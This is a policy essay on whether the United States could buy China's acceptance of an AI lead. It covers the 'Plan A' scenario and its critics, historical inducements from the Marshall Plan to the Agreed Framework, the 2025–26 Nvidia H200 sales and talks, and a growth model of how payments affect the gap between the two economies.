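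Rivals could still jam or hack American spacecraft, aim lasers at them from the ground or attack launch sites, so their bargaining power in space may last longer than their share of launches suggests. It could disappear, though, if the United States learned to defend against such attacks. The same discussion covers whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead in industry on Earth. If one country expected to lead in space and the other on Earth, they could trade a share of one for a share of the other.

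Plan A's epilogue extends the division to other galaxies. Each person receives a ticket worth, on average, about one ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and may sell it. Alexander mentions that the authors considered what kind of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies. They left the subject out of the main text to avoid putting off policymakers in Washington.

Each country's share depends heavily on the rule chosen. Equal tickets would give Chinese citizens about 17 percent of the total and Americans about 4 percent. If each country instead claimed whatever it could reach first, the United States might take almost everything. An American government would therefore give up much more by accepting equal tickets than by accepting 35 percent of the world's computers and robots.

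Trade would gradually make an equal division unequal. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that people who were rich before AGI could buy other people's galaxies, and their descendants would own them forever. Everyone else would be rich by 2026 standards but belong to a permanent underclass. The essay otherwise praises Plan A, and ranks the future it describes among the best 5 percent of expected futures.

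Existing fortunes might not buy much, however, because a person who owned a ten-billionth of the universe would have little use for anything a present-day billionaire could offer. The greater danger may be that people sell their claims before they understand what they are worth, as Russians did with their privatization vouchers in the 1990s. Governments could delay the first sales, or let people lease their claims for a century instead of selling them.

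Claims could also be released in stages. One percent of the sun's energy is about 22 million times what reaches the Earth. An economy that already used all the sunlight falling on the Earth, and doubled its energy use every year, the fastest growth that Plan A allows, would take about 24 years to need that 1 percent. The two powers could therefore divide claims to that 1 percent now and leave the rest of the solar system for more than two decades.

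But whoever was stronger after those 24 years could demand better terms. A weaker country would want to fix the proportions now and postpone only the release, perhaps on condition that both sides keep the agreement until then. It would still need some way to stop the stronger country from taking the remaining 99 percent by force.

### No procedure for settling disputes

Plan A describes how each country would find out what the other was doing, but says much less about how they would decide what to allow. In the scenario, a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way to make AI that learns continuously on the job. Chinese regulators approve, but American regulators think it is dangerous because nobody could test in advance what such a system might learn later. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

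*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is hardly an agreement. Treaties usually replace some of the threats with rules, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. A government would be reluctant to make its economy vulnerable to a rival without knowing how to resolve a quarrel short of destroying both sides' computers. The essay suggests that the lack of a dispute procedure may be deliberate, because any procedure that suited the United States would probably be unacceptable to China.

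One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better idea. The author argued that public research and mutual vulnerability would greatly improve the present situation, even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials who distrusted each other constantly discussed who would do what.

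Those allies had a common enemy whose armies they could see. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. With AI, the warning might come from a panel of experts who disagree about whether an experiment is dangerous.

The two governments could agree on a default, such as leaving the ceiling where it is until both want to raise it. This would settle the dispute over continuous learning without threats. It would also give each side a veto, which it could use to demand payment for its consent.

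### A China that may not think it is losing

The second objection in *Is it Actually a Deal?* is that a country as confident as China is unlikely to conclude within a few years that only one of the most intrusive agreements in history could save it. The United States leads China by about eight months in AI, and it also leads in space launches and commercial jets. But China makes more electric cars, batteries, solar panels, industrial robots, humanoid robots and power plants. Even if an eight-month lead in AI would be decisive, Beijing might not recognise this in time.

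The author who replied conceded that this would seriously weaken China's reasons for a deal. If China were catching up, though, the United States would have more reason to want one, because the country that is falling behind usually gains most from a tie.

This answer works if the two governments agree about who is falling behind. In the opening example, a side that thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning won't accept a share below 58 percent. If both sides think this, their demands total 116 percent. No division satisfies both if each believes its own chance of winning is above about 73 percent. Public research and shared inspections would help correct such mistakes, but the governments would have to agree to these measures first.

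Many people in Washington would also reject a settlement with China. The Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy says "a decent peace" is possible on terms that favour Americans and that China can accept. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, says this claim has no substance. Friedman adds that a president couldn't carry out Plan A alone. American data centres belong to private companies, Congress controls the budget, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent.

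### Permanent power for autocracies

To verify the agreement, both governments would install devices that can read what passes through the world's AI data centres. *Is it Actually a Deal?* presents this as alarming because nearly all business, engineering and politics in the scenario depends on AI. Plan A promises some privacy by forbidding companies to store certain users' conversations. But it caps the computing power with the full guarantee at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, compared with 100 billion for uses without any guarantee. Neither government would lose its computers for breaking the privacy promise.

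The author replied that every likely alternative would be worse, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI and the public would know less about it. The author added that the plan would still work with much more private use. Another participant asked why the Chinese government, or any other, would choose the private version if it could have the agreement without it.

In 2040, when researchers are confident that AI systems can be trusted, the scenario also gives the systems final control over things like nuclear weapons. Human governments continue to make policy, and the AI prevents anybody from seizing power in a coup. This would protect elections in a democracy, but in China it might also protect the Communist Party from revolution and so make its rule permanent.

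Public research and having many AI companies would make it harder for one country or company to dominate the world, but they would do less to protect people whose own government could monitor everything they asked an AI. An American president who signed the agreement would be accepting this risk on behalf of China's people, about a sixth of humanity, although refusing to sign wouldn't make China democratic either.

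The problem would be greater in space, where a government might control its people's claims for millions of years. The epilogue prohibits slavery and torture everywhere. Readers have asked whether this would stop religious or political fanatics from shaping the minds of everyone born in their territory. One author answered that sufficiently wise AI could probably work out better rules, but admitted that such wisdom would be hard to build and might not come by default. A right to leave would help if people knew about it and had somewhere to go.

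### Building AGI together

Plan A lets each country keep its own AI companies. A proposal in the online publication Lawfare instead recommends that the United States and China develop the most advanced AI in a joint laboratory. Scientists from both countries would work on the same system, so neither government would have to guess what the other's best researchers were doing.

The leader would give up the right to go ahead alone. It would also have to bring its best methods into the joint laboratory, although it would have to publish most of these under Plan A anyway. It would still need inspectors, because either country could use what its scientists had learned to run a secret programme. The hardest disputes might be about the system itself. Under Plan A, American and Chinese models can give different accounts of Taiwan's history, but a joint laboratory would have to decide how a single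 model should answer questions about it.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* looks at an AGI project with more members, modeled on the satellite consortium. In the early 1960s, the American government wanted a global communications system under its own leadership, partly to win a victory in the space race and gain foreign support against the Soviet Union. A similar AGI project would give other countries a stake in an American-led effort. Forethought says the model is worth considering but doesn't claim that an international project is the right approach.

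Forethought leaves membership, votes, benefits and enforcement to later work, and these would determine how much the United States gave up. With 51 percent of the votes and decisions by simple majority, it would give up some profits but keep control, leaving China in much the same position as a minority shareholder in Bostrom's AGI Corp. If important decisions needed two thirds of the votes, the United States would have to persuade other members, but it could still outvote China with its allies' help. Only a veto would give China the protection it has under Plan A, but the original Intelsat was designed to compete with America's main rival.

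| Arrangement | What the leader gives up | What the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Its technical lead, its companies' research secrets and the safety of its newest data centres | Its own companies and regulators, and the largest national share of computing power |
| Joint US–Chinese laboratory | A separate programme for the most advanced AI, and the right to proceed without China | A direct part in every decision, and close knowledge of the rival's work in the laboratory |
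| Project modelled on Intelsat | Part of the profits, and as many votes as the rules give to others | Control, if it holds a majority of the votes and a majority is enough |

None of these arrangements is close to adoption. Shortly before the September summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the worst dangers. Friedman would start with such limited steps, including notifications, visits to declared civilian data centres and some relief from export controls, and would treat Plan A as a distant goal. Governments could withdraw from small commitments that went badly, and would learn whether the other side keeps its word. But over several years of small steps, the two countries could move from the situation at the top of the opening table to the one at the bottom, where the leader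 has little reason left to share.

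## How comparable offers have fared, from the Marshall Plan to chip sales

Governments have tried to buy a rival's cooperation before, sometimes successfully. No past case closely matches a bargain over AI, because none of the paying states was about to outgrow the rest of the world. But the recipients had many of the fears a rival would have about an AI offer, and the paying states kept some kinds of promises much better than others.

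| Case | What the payers offered | What they asked |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall Plan, 1947 | American money to rebuild Europe, about $13 billion in the end | A joint recovery programme, and information about each member's economy |
| Atoms for Peace, 1953, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Civilian nuclear technology and, in the treaty, talks on disarmament | Peaceful use only and, in the treaty, a promise never to acquire nuclear weapons |
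| West German payments to Moscow, 1990 | DM 12 billion in grants and an interest-free loan of DM 3 billion | The withdrawal of Soviet troops from East Germany, and a united Germany in NATO |
| Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994 | Two nuclear power reactors, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first one was ready | A freeze on the reactors that could make plutonium for bombs, and later their dismantling |

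### The Marshall Plan and Stalin's refusal

After the Second World War, the United States had a lead that resembles the one AI might bring. It made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods, and until August 1949 it was the only country with the atomic bomb. On 5 June 1947, Secretary of State George Marshall announced at Harvard that the United States would help Europe rebuild. He said American policy was "not against any country or doctrine", which left the offer open to the Soviet Union. He also warned that governments that obstructed other countries' recovery would get no help.

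American officials didn't much want Moscow to accept Marshall Plan aid. George Kennan, who led the State Department's planning staff, advised offering it on terms that would lead the Soviet Union either to contribute to the programme or to exclude itself. Congress would probably have refused to pay for Soviet recovery.

Stalin nevertheless considered the offer seriously. The Soviet economist Yevgeny Varga advised that the United States needed foreign customers to avoid a slump, so Moscow might get American credit without conceding much. At the end of June, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov went to Paris with a large team of advisers. He proposed that each country list its needs and that Washington then say how much it would pay. Britain and France wanted a joint programme based on a survey of every country's resources. Molotov called this interference in the countries' sovereignty and left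 on 2 July. Czechoslovakia accepted an invitation to the next conference, but a week after Molotov left, Stalin summoned its leaders to Moscow and made them withdraw.

*New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky, 1994) drew on newly opened Soviet archives. Parrish concludes that Stalin was interested in the money but came to see the joint programme as an attempt to build a Western bloc and loosen his control of Eastern Europe. He therefore seems to have cared more about what Washington offered other countries than about what it offered the Soviet Union.

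Participating countries received their money between 1948 and the end of 1951, mostly as grants. This cost the United States about 1 percent of its output a year. The American payment to China in the opening example would take five times that share. The United States and the recipients largely kept the terms, but relations with Moscow got worse. In September 1947 the Soviet Union set up the Cominform to bring foreign communist parties into line, and in February 1948 the Czechoslovak communists seized power.

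The Marshall Plan worked very well in the countries that accepted it, but Stalin responded to isolation by consolidating his own bloc, which lasted four decades. Amodei's entente would similarly try to isolate its adversaries. China has more trading partners than Stalin had, and could also build its own bloc instead of accepting the entente's terms.

### Civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint

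Amodei and Aschenbrenner both cite the sharing of civilian nuclear technology as a precedent for their offers. It began on 8 December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give uranium and other nuclear materials to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and generating electricity.

The proposal also had a competitive purpose. Eisenhower wrote in his diary two days later that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. The Soviet leaders therefore had reason to check whether the offer would weaken their relative position. According to Gerard Smith, an aide to the American secretary of state, Molotov raised a different objection in 1954, warning that civilian reactors would spread material usable in bombs, and Smith had to explain to the surprised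 secretary that this was true.

India's 1974 nuclear test supported Molotov's argument that peaceful nuclear aid could produce material for weapons. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor and the United States had supplied heavy water to run it, both on condition that India use them peacefully. India made the device with plutonium from that reactor and described the test as a peaceful explosion.

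The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, has stricter terms. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept international inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to share in peaceful nuclear technology, and all members agree to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Most non-nuclear members have kept their commitments. North Korea is the only one known to have left the treaty and built a bomb.

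The nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain less well. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but mainly because of agreements Washington and Moscow made outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. In 2008 the main supplier countries also agreed to let India buy nuclear technology, although it had never signed the treaty. This weakened the reward for restraint, because India had built a bomb and now received much of what other countries got for agreeing not to build one.

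It isn't clear how much the technology itself contributed to restraint. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), a study of civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000, found that countries which received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they faced security threats. Nicholas L. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found little connection between running nuclear power stations and acquiring a bomb. Miller argues that a civilian programme attracts foreign scrutiny and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. If he is right, the bargain works partly because recipients depend on the supplier, a dependence that AI recipients also have reason to fear.

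The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty resembles the proposal in O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" more than it resembles an offer to China. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it together, mainly to restrain other countries, and neither offered the other benefits in return for its consent. AI would also be harder to monitor, because inspectors can measure the uranium and plutonium at a power station, but a recipient could copy a model's weights without leaving anything for them to count.

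In October 1957, the Soviet Union agreed to give China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make more. It cancelled the offer in June 1959 and called its experts home the following year. Chinese scientists continued alone, named their project 596 after the year and month of the refusal, and tested a bomb in October 1964. If the United States promised chips or models, Chinese leaders would remember that a stronger partner can withdraw its offer and that China has managed without such a partner.

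### West German money for a Soviet withdrawal

In 1990 the Soviet Union had well over 300,000 soldiers in East Germany and, as one of the four victors of the Second World War, a legal say in German unification. It was also running out of foreign currency. *A Broken Promise?* (Sarotte, 2014) quotes Robert Gates, then a White House official, as saying the American aim was to "bribe the Soviets out". West Germany would provide the money.

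Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government started with smaller sums, subsidising food deliveries early in the year and guaranteeing a bank loan of DM 5 billion in the summer. In July, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that a united Germany could belong to NATO. He and Kohl then haggled by telephone over the cost of removing Soviet troops. On 7 September Kohl offered DM 8 billion, and Gorbachev replied that this would lead nowhere. Three days later they settled on the sums in the table, and on 12 September the foreign ministers signed the treaty that restored full German sovereignty.

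Almost two thirds of the grant paid for housing in the Soviet Union. Without it, tens of thousands of officers and their families would have come home with nowhere to live, which would have been dangerous for a government that many of its generals already distrusted. Kohl's money therefore reduced one of the risks Gorbachev took by accepting the deal.

Both sides kept to these terms, even after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Germany went on paying Russia, and in 1992 added DM 550 million for a faster withdrawal. The last Russian troops left on 31 August 1994, four months early. Germany honoured its promise to a state that had become much weaker since signing, as a rival would need an AI leader to do.

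But the payments had features that an AI offer might lack. They were small, with the whole DM 12 billion equal to about half a percent of one year's West German output. They also ended after four years, and for most of that time Russia still had soldiers in Germany whose departure it could have delayed. This resembles the earlier idea of exchanging payments for security in stages. Moscow also kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so it didn't have to trust Germany with its survival.

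Soviet leaders had less success getting limits on NATO. In February 1990, US Secretary of State James Baker asked Gorbachev whether he would prefer a united Germany in a NATO that would not move "one inch" eastward. The treaty did restrict foreign troops and nuclear weapons in former East Germany, and the Western allies have respected those restrictions. But it did not limit which other countries could join the alliance, and Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 1999.

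Historians disagree about whether this broke a promise. Sarotte finds that Western leaders raised the idea of limiting NATO's future borders but never formally agreed to it. Mark Kramer's *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (2009) argues that the discussions concerned only Germany. Either way, Moscow got the commitments that specified a sum, a date or a boundary, but little from the conversations about its wider security. A promise to share "the benefits of AI" would resemble those conversations more than the housing money.

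It is also hard to know how much the money changed. Gorbachev had conceded in Washington at the end of May that Germans could choose their own alliance, more than three months before he and Kohl agreed on the final sum. The payments may have secured the timing and orderliness of a retreat that Moscow could no longer afford to avoid.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In the spring of 1994, North Korea removed spent fuel from a reactor at Yongbyon. It could have extracted enough plutonium from the fuel for several bombs, and the United States considered bombing the site. After former president Jimmy Carter met the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, the two governments negotiated instead and signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October.

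Under the agreement, North Korea would immediately stop operating and building reactors of this type. An international consortium would build two power reactors less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003. Inspectors could investigate North Korea's past plutonium production only once much of the first new reactor was built, and the consortium would deliver that reactor's key nuclear parts only after the inspectors had finished, so each side held something back. Washington also promised to move towards normal relations and to give formal assurances against the use of nuclear weapons.

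The North Koreans doubted that they would ever get the reactors. President Clinton therefore wrote to their new leader, Kim Jong Il, promising to use the full powers of his office to have them built. If the consortium failed, he would provide them from the United States, subject to the approval of Congress. Less than three weeks after the agreement was signed, Republicans won control of Congress, and many of them disliked it.

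North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years. The American oil deliveries often came late because Congress was slow to fund them. The reactors fell far behind schedule, although South Korea and Japan had agreed to pay most of the estimated $4.6 billion cost. The consortium poured the first concrete only in August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea secretly bought equipment from Pakistan to enrich uranium, another way to make material for a bomb.

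In October 2002, the George W. Bush administration confronted North Korea about uranium enrichment, and the agreement collapsed within months. The consortium stopped oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

Americans who wanted to end the agreement saw the intelligence on uranium enrichment as proof that North Korea had taken the payments while cheating. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, wrote in his memoir that it was "the hammer I had been looking for". Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, argues in *Hinge Points* (2023) that the United States should have dealt with enrichment without giving up the freeze on plutonium. The uranium programme was probably years from producing a bomb, but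 North Korea could use the plutonium as soon as the inspectors left.

Both fears that can ruin an AI bargain came true under the Agreed Framework. North Korea secretly developed another weapon while accepting payment, and a new American government was glad of a reason to stop paying. The agreement lasted eight years, compared with an average of ten in the earlier example, where each year brings a 10 percent chance that a new government cuts the payments. It differs from an AI offer because the United States already had overwhelming power and the weaker side was the one acquiring a dangerous technology. North Korea could therefore regain its leverage by restarting a reactor, while a state that had fallen far behind in AI might have no comparable way to regain its own.

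### Ukraine and Libya as warnings

Other governments have drawn harsher lessons from two later cases. After the Soviet Union dissolved, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia, and the last left in 1996. In return it received fuel for its power stations, debt relief and money for dismantling missiles. Russia, the United States and Britain also assured Ukraine in Budapest on 5 December 1994 that they would respect its borders and not use force against it.

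Ukraine received the fuel, but Russia broke its assurance by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain had not promised to fight for Ukraine and did not do so. A few days before the 2022 invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that if the signatories failed even to consult, Ukraine would have every right to doubt the whole 1994 settlement.

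Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States lifted most of its sanctions within a year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In 2011, NATO aircraft supported an uprising in which rebels killed Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. The published terms had included no promise to protect him, and his nuclear programme had been far from producing a bomb. But North Korea's foreign ministry said in March 2011 that the Americans had used sweet words to disarm Libya before attacking it. Libya's gains in trade and diplomatic recognition didn't reassure North Korea's government, which was thinking about its own survival, and Beijing might judge a share of AI-created wealth the same way.

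### What research on inducements finds

Economists' usual advice, to make an offer that leaves both sides better off, is little help in predicting when such offers work. David Baldwin (1971), in *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, complained that political scientists studied threats at length and neglected promises. He pointed out that a promise has to be kept when it succeeds, whereas a threat is most burdensome to its maker when it fails and has to be carried out.

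If a leader is 90 percent sure that a rival will comply, and either rewarding or punishing the rival would cost 100, a promise costs 90 on average and a threat only 10, because the reward is due when the rival complies and the punishment only when it refuses. A government confident of compliance will therefore tend to prefer threats. One that expects refusal can promise a lot at little expected cost, so rivals may reasonably suspect that a generous offer was made in the expectation that they would turn it down. As an AI leader grew richer, it could pay rivals more easily, but it would also grow more confident of compliance and so find threats more attractive.

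Baldwin added that whether something counts as a reward depends on what the recipient expected. Withholding aid that a country has come to rely on is a punishment, and ending a punishment may not seem like a reward to its target.

In *The Trouble with Carrots* (1999), Daniel Drezner argued that economic inducements are most common between countries that don't expect to fight, particularly democracies. Adversaries worry that the payment will strengthen an enemy or that the other side won't deliver, so they tend to use sanctions instead. The kind of offer an AI leader would need to make to its rivals is therefore the least common.

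In *Getting What You Want* (2010), Miroslav Nincic studied American policy towards hostile governments, including North Korea and Iran. He distinguishes a simple exchange, in which a government changes one policy in return for a benefit, from a slower process in which contact and trade change what the government wants. In his view, both work best when the regime has begun to lose support at home and can use the benefits to regain it. Gorbachev's position in 1990 fits this description. By the same reasoning, a secure and confident Chinese leadership would be a poor candidate for either approach.

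Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) also considers the recipient country's domestic politics. She argues that leaders who stay in power by promoting trade and foreign investment have tended to avoid nuclear weapons, because a bomb would endanger their countries' exports. Leaders who depend on protected industries and the armed forces have less to gain from openness, and foreign rewards may strengthen their opponents. China doesn't fit neatly into either group. Its economy depends heavily on exports, but the Communist Party has made technological self-reliance a goal and supports a large domestic chip industry that American competition would hurt.

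Such cases make it hard to tell how often inducements work. Governments often offer them only after threats have failed, so the offers go to the most stubborn opponents and look ineffective. But governments that accept may already have been moving in the desired direction, so the offer gets credit for a change that was coming anyway. Most offers to adversaries also come with sanctions or military pressure. North Korea, for instance, signed the Agreed Framework after the United States had prepared for war.

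The United Nations Security Council allows a cleaner test, because ten of its 15 seats rotate among countries on two-year terms. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, found that American aid to a developing country rises by an average of 59 percent while that country has a seat. The increase is largest in years when the council's votes matter most, and aid falls back soon after the term ends. The United States evidently pays for cooperation, but it stops paying when the recipient no longer has a vote, as the commitment problem would lead a rival to expect. Most of these recipients, however, were small, friendly countries that were trading a vote rather than their long-term security.

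### Selling AI chips to China

American chip sales to China are the closest current case, although Washington charged for access instead of paying for acquiescence. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from FDD, an American research institute that opposed the sales, described the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the best chip Nvidia could previously export there. It warned that the sales would help the Chinese military and that China would treat the concession as a precedent in negotiations.

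Trump said he had discussed the chip sales with Xi but announced no Chinese promise in return. The sales offered China useful technology on commercial terms and were supposed to please its government, but the authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases and exclude the chips from subsidies.

The detailed American rules of January 2026 added to that resistance. Chips bound for China had to pass through the United States for testing, which, according to Fudan University, increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. Fudan also argued that by accepting the revenue charge, China would let Washington profit from China's computing infrastructure and recognise American authority over the rules of the supply chain. In Baldwin's terms, many in China saw the sales as a partial and expensive relaxation of a punishment rather than the reward Washington considered them to be.

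By May, the United States had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Trump said China had chosen not to buy because it wanted to develop its own chips, while Fudan partly blamed American licensing conditions and security reviews.

Deliveries began in the summer. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported the first shipments in late August. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips and were allowed up to 100,000 each, according to 快科技's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Even under the lower reported limit, each had received about 13 percent of what it was allowed to buy. Sales then grew quickly, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite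 US Approval* (2026). The US government's 25 percent share of that would be $600 million.

The trade stopped in November, although Washington hadn't withdrawn its permission for the sales. On the 16th, it barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers. The next day, Nvidia's acting chief executive said the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China and didn't include them in its forecast.

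Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that China had been refusing most deliveries even before Nvidia halted sales. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, explained that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware. A legal supply of the older H200 chips was also worth less to Chinese companies because they could already use better ones. Every leading Chinese model shows signs that its developers trained it, perhaps in data centres abroad, on newer Nvidia chips that Washington bans from export to China.

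Even these limited sales were unpopular in Washington. In May, according to Fudan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that Trump had allowed some sales but said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. In December, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips smuggled into China. The committee's Republican chairman said the matter had "jeopardized" national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Its leading Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit. A president who proposed giving China part of America's AI wealth would face the same critics and would have no revenue to offer as a justification.

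The sales are weak evidence of what China would do if it were losing badly. In 2026 it was refusing second-tier chips while it still hoped to build its own, and the amounts were tiny compared with a share of an AI boom. But the episode suggests that Beijing discounts benefits that Washington can withdraw. Deliveries ended less than a year after Trump's announcement, which can't have made Beijing value such benefits more highly.

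### The US–Chinese talks on AI

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The second Trump administration let them lapse, then agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume them. The first new meeting took place in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Holding the talks there made it easier to trade concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs or chips. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) had argued against such exchanges because both countries have their own reasons to reduce the worst dangers, so neither should demand chips or tariff cuts in return. She would settle for each side understanding what the other fears and how it is responding. She reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had warned that safety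 talks might become another way to contain China. Stalin was similarly suspicious of the Marshall Plan's joint programme.

An offer of wealth differs from a safety agreement because the leader would be paying the rival to accept harm to its own position. Negotiating the two separately might therefore protect cooperation on safety if the talks over money failed. But the leader would then need another way to assure China that the money would arrive.

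Xi's visit to Washington later that month produced eight agreed outcomes, listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The item on AI provides only for the incident channel and an exchange of views on the technology's "risks and benefits", and does not commit either side to share the benefits. The main economic item is a reciprocal cut in tariffs on $30 billion of goods.

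In September, Trump was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release. After the summit, Trump said that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The dispute over chip exports remained unresolved.

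As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly offered a rival a share of the wealth it expects from AI. Governments have, however, offered AI technology to countries they hope to win over. In July, China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, and Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators saw this as a reason for Washington's interest in talks. The only regular AI-related payment between the two leading powers in 2026 went from the follower, China, to the leader, the United States. A quarter of what Chinese companies paid for each H200 chip was due to the US government.

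## Whether a rival's acceptance would make the lead decisive

No government has tested whether a rival would accept a share of AI wealth. If China accepted one and kept its word, the United States would have no reason to fear an attack on its data centres or an embargo on the parts and materials it buys abroad. It could keep reinvesting its output, and its lead might grow until no other country could contest it.

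### What acceptance would remove

A rival's consent could also open foreign markets to the leader. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson asks whether American AI companies could use their profits to buy most of the world's factories and machines. A hostile government would block such purchases, but one that had agreed not to obstruct the leader might allow them.

If the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's, the follower could hardly catch up by investing more. Sytsma calculates that a leader putting a tenth of its income into AI hardware would spend as much on it each year as the follower produced in ten years.

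A rival can accept the leader's advance and still copy its technology, which is the obstacle Davidson takes most seriously. Acquiescence, as Belfield describes it in *The rival AI deployment problem*, doesn't require a state to give up its own AI programme. The leader could pay extra for a promise not to copy, but would have trouble checking whether the rival kept it.

American companies would also spread the technology by selling it abroad, and Davidson warns that a ban on such sales might drive customers to Chinese competitors. He says the companies could instead instruct their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy new products.

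Sytsma acknowledges that even a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent. Such an advantage also wouldn't, by itself, let the leader dictate to a rival with secure nuclear weapons.

### How payments change the gap

To illustrate how payments could affect the lead, suppose the leader's output grows by 150 percent a year and the rival's by 100 percent. These rates come from Alexander's example in *Introducing Plan A*, but this illustration leaves out Plan A's limits on unequal growth. The ratio of the leader's output to the rival's is then multiplied by 1.25 every year (2.5 divided by 2), and by about 9.3 over ten years.

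Now suppose that each country's growth depends on the output it keeps, and that the leader gives the rival a tenth of its output every year. If the rival's people consume all of it, the leader grows by 135 percent a year and the rival still grows by 100 percent. The ratio of the leader's output to the rival's then grows by a factor of about 5.0 in ten years. The leader would have to give up a third of its output every year to keep the ratio constant.

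If the rival instead invests the payment at its own rate of return, each unit it receives adds another unit to its yearly output. With L for the leader's output and R for the rival's, the growth rates are:

Leader: 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35

Rival: 1 + 0.1 × L/R

The leader and the rival grow at the same rate when the leader's output is 3.5 times the rival's, which leaves the rival with about 22 percent of their joint output. The rival's share moves towards that level whether it starts above or below it.

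The table shows the leader's output as a multiple of the rival's if the two start out equal.

| What the leader gives | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.3 | 87 | Grows without limit |
| A tenth of its output, which the rival consumes | 5.0 | 25 | Grows without limit |
| A tenth of its output, which the rival invests | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| No money, but technology that lets the rival grow by 150 percent too | 1 | 1 | 1 |

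The leader can gain a larger lead if it pays the rival less. If the rival invested a payment of 5 percent of the leader's output, the same share as the guaranteed income in the opening example, the ratio of the leader's output to the rival's would level off at 8.5. With a payment of 20 percent, the two economies would end up equal. To reach a hundredfold gap, the leader would have to pay less than about half a percent. In the earlier bargaining example, even a rival that cared only about income needed about 3 percent to accept.

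By paying late, the leader could give the rival far more for the same loss of relative position. Suppose the rival consumes the payments and the leader makes them in only five of the ten years. The ratio then grows by a factor of 6.8, whichever five years the leader chooses. But payments in the last five years would be about 98 times as large as payments in the first five, because the leader's economy would have grown. The rival, however, would want the money early, while it could still punish a breach.

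The cost of a payment also depends on where the lead comes from. In Sytsma's model, when hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, a lead without an intelligence explosion keeps growing only if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Here μ measures how strongly a lead in income increases investment in hardware, and β, as before, measures learning from wider use. λh and λx are the rates at which the hardware and technology gaps change on their own. If β is 0.5 and both λ terms are −0.2, the lead grows when μ is above about 0.057. A leader with a μ of 0.06 would pull away, but if its payments cut μ by a tenth, to 0.054, the rival would catch up.

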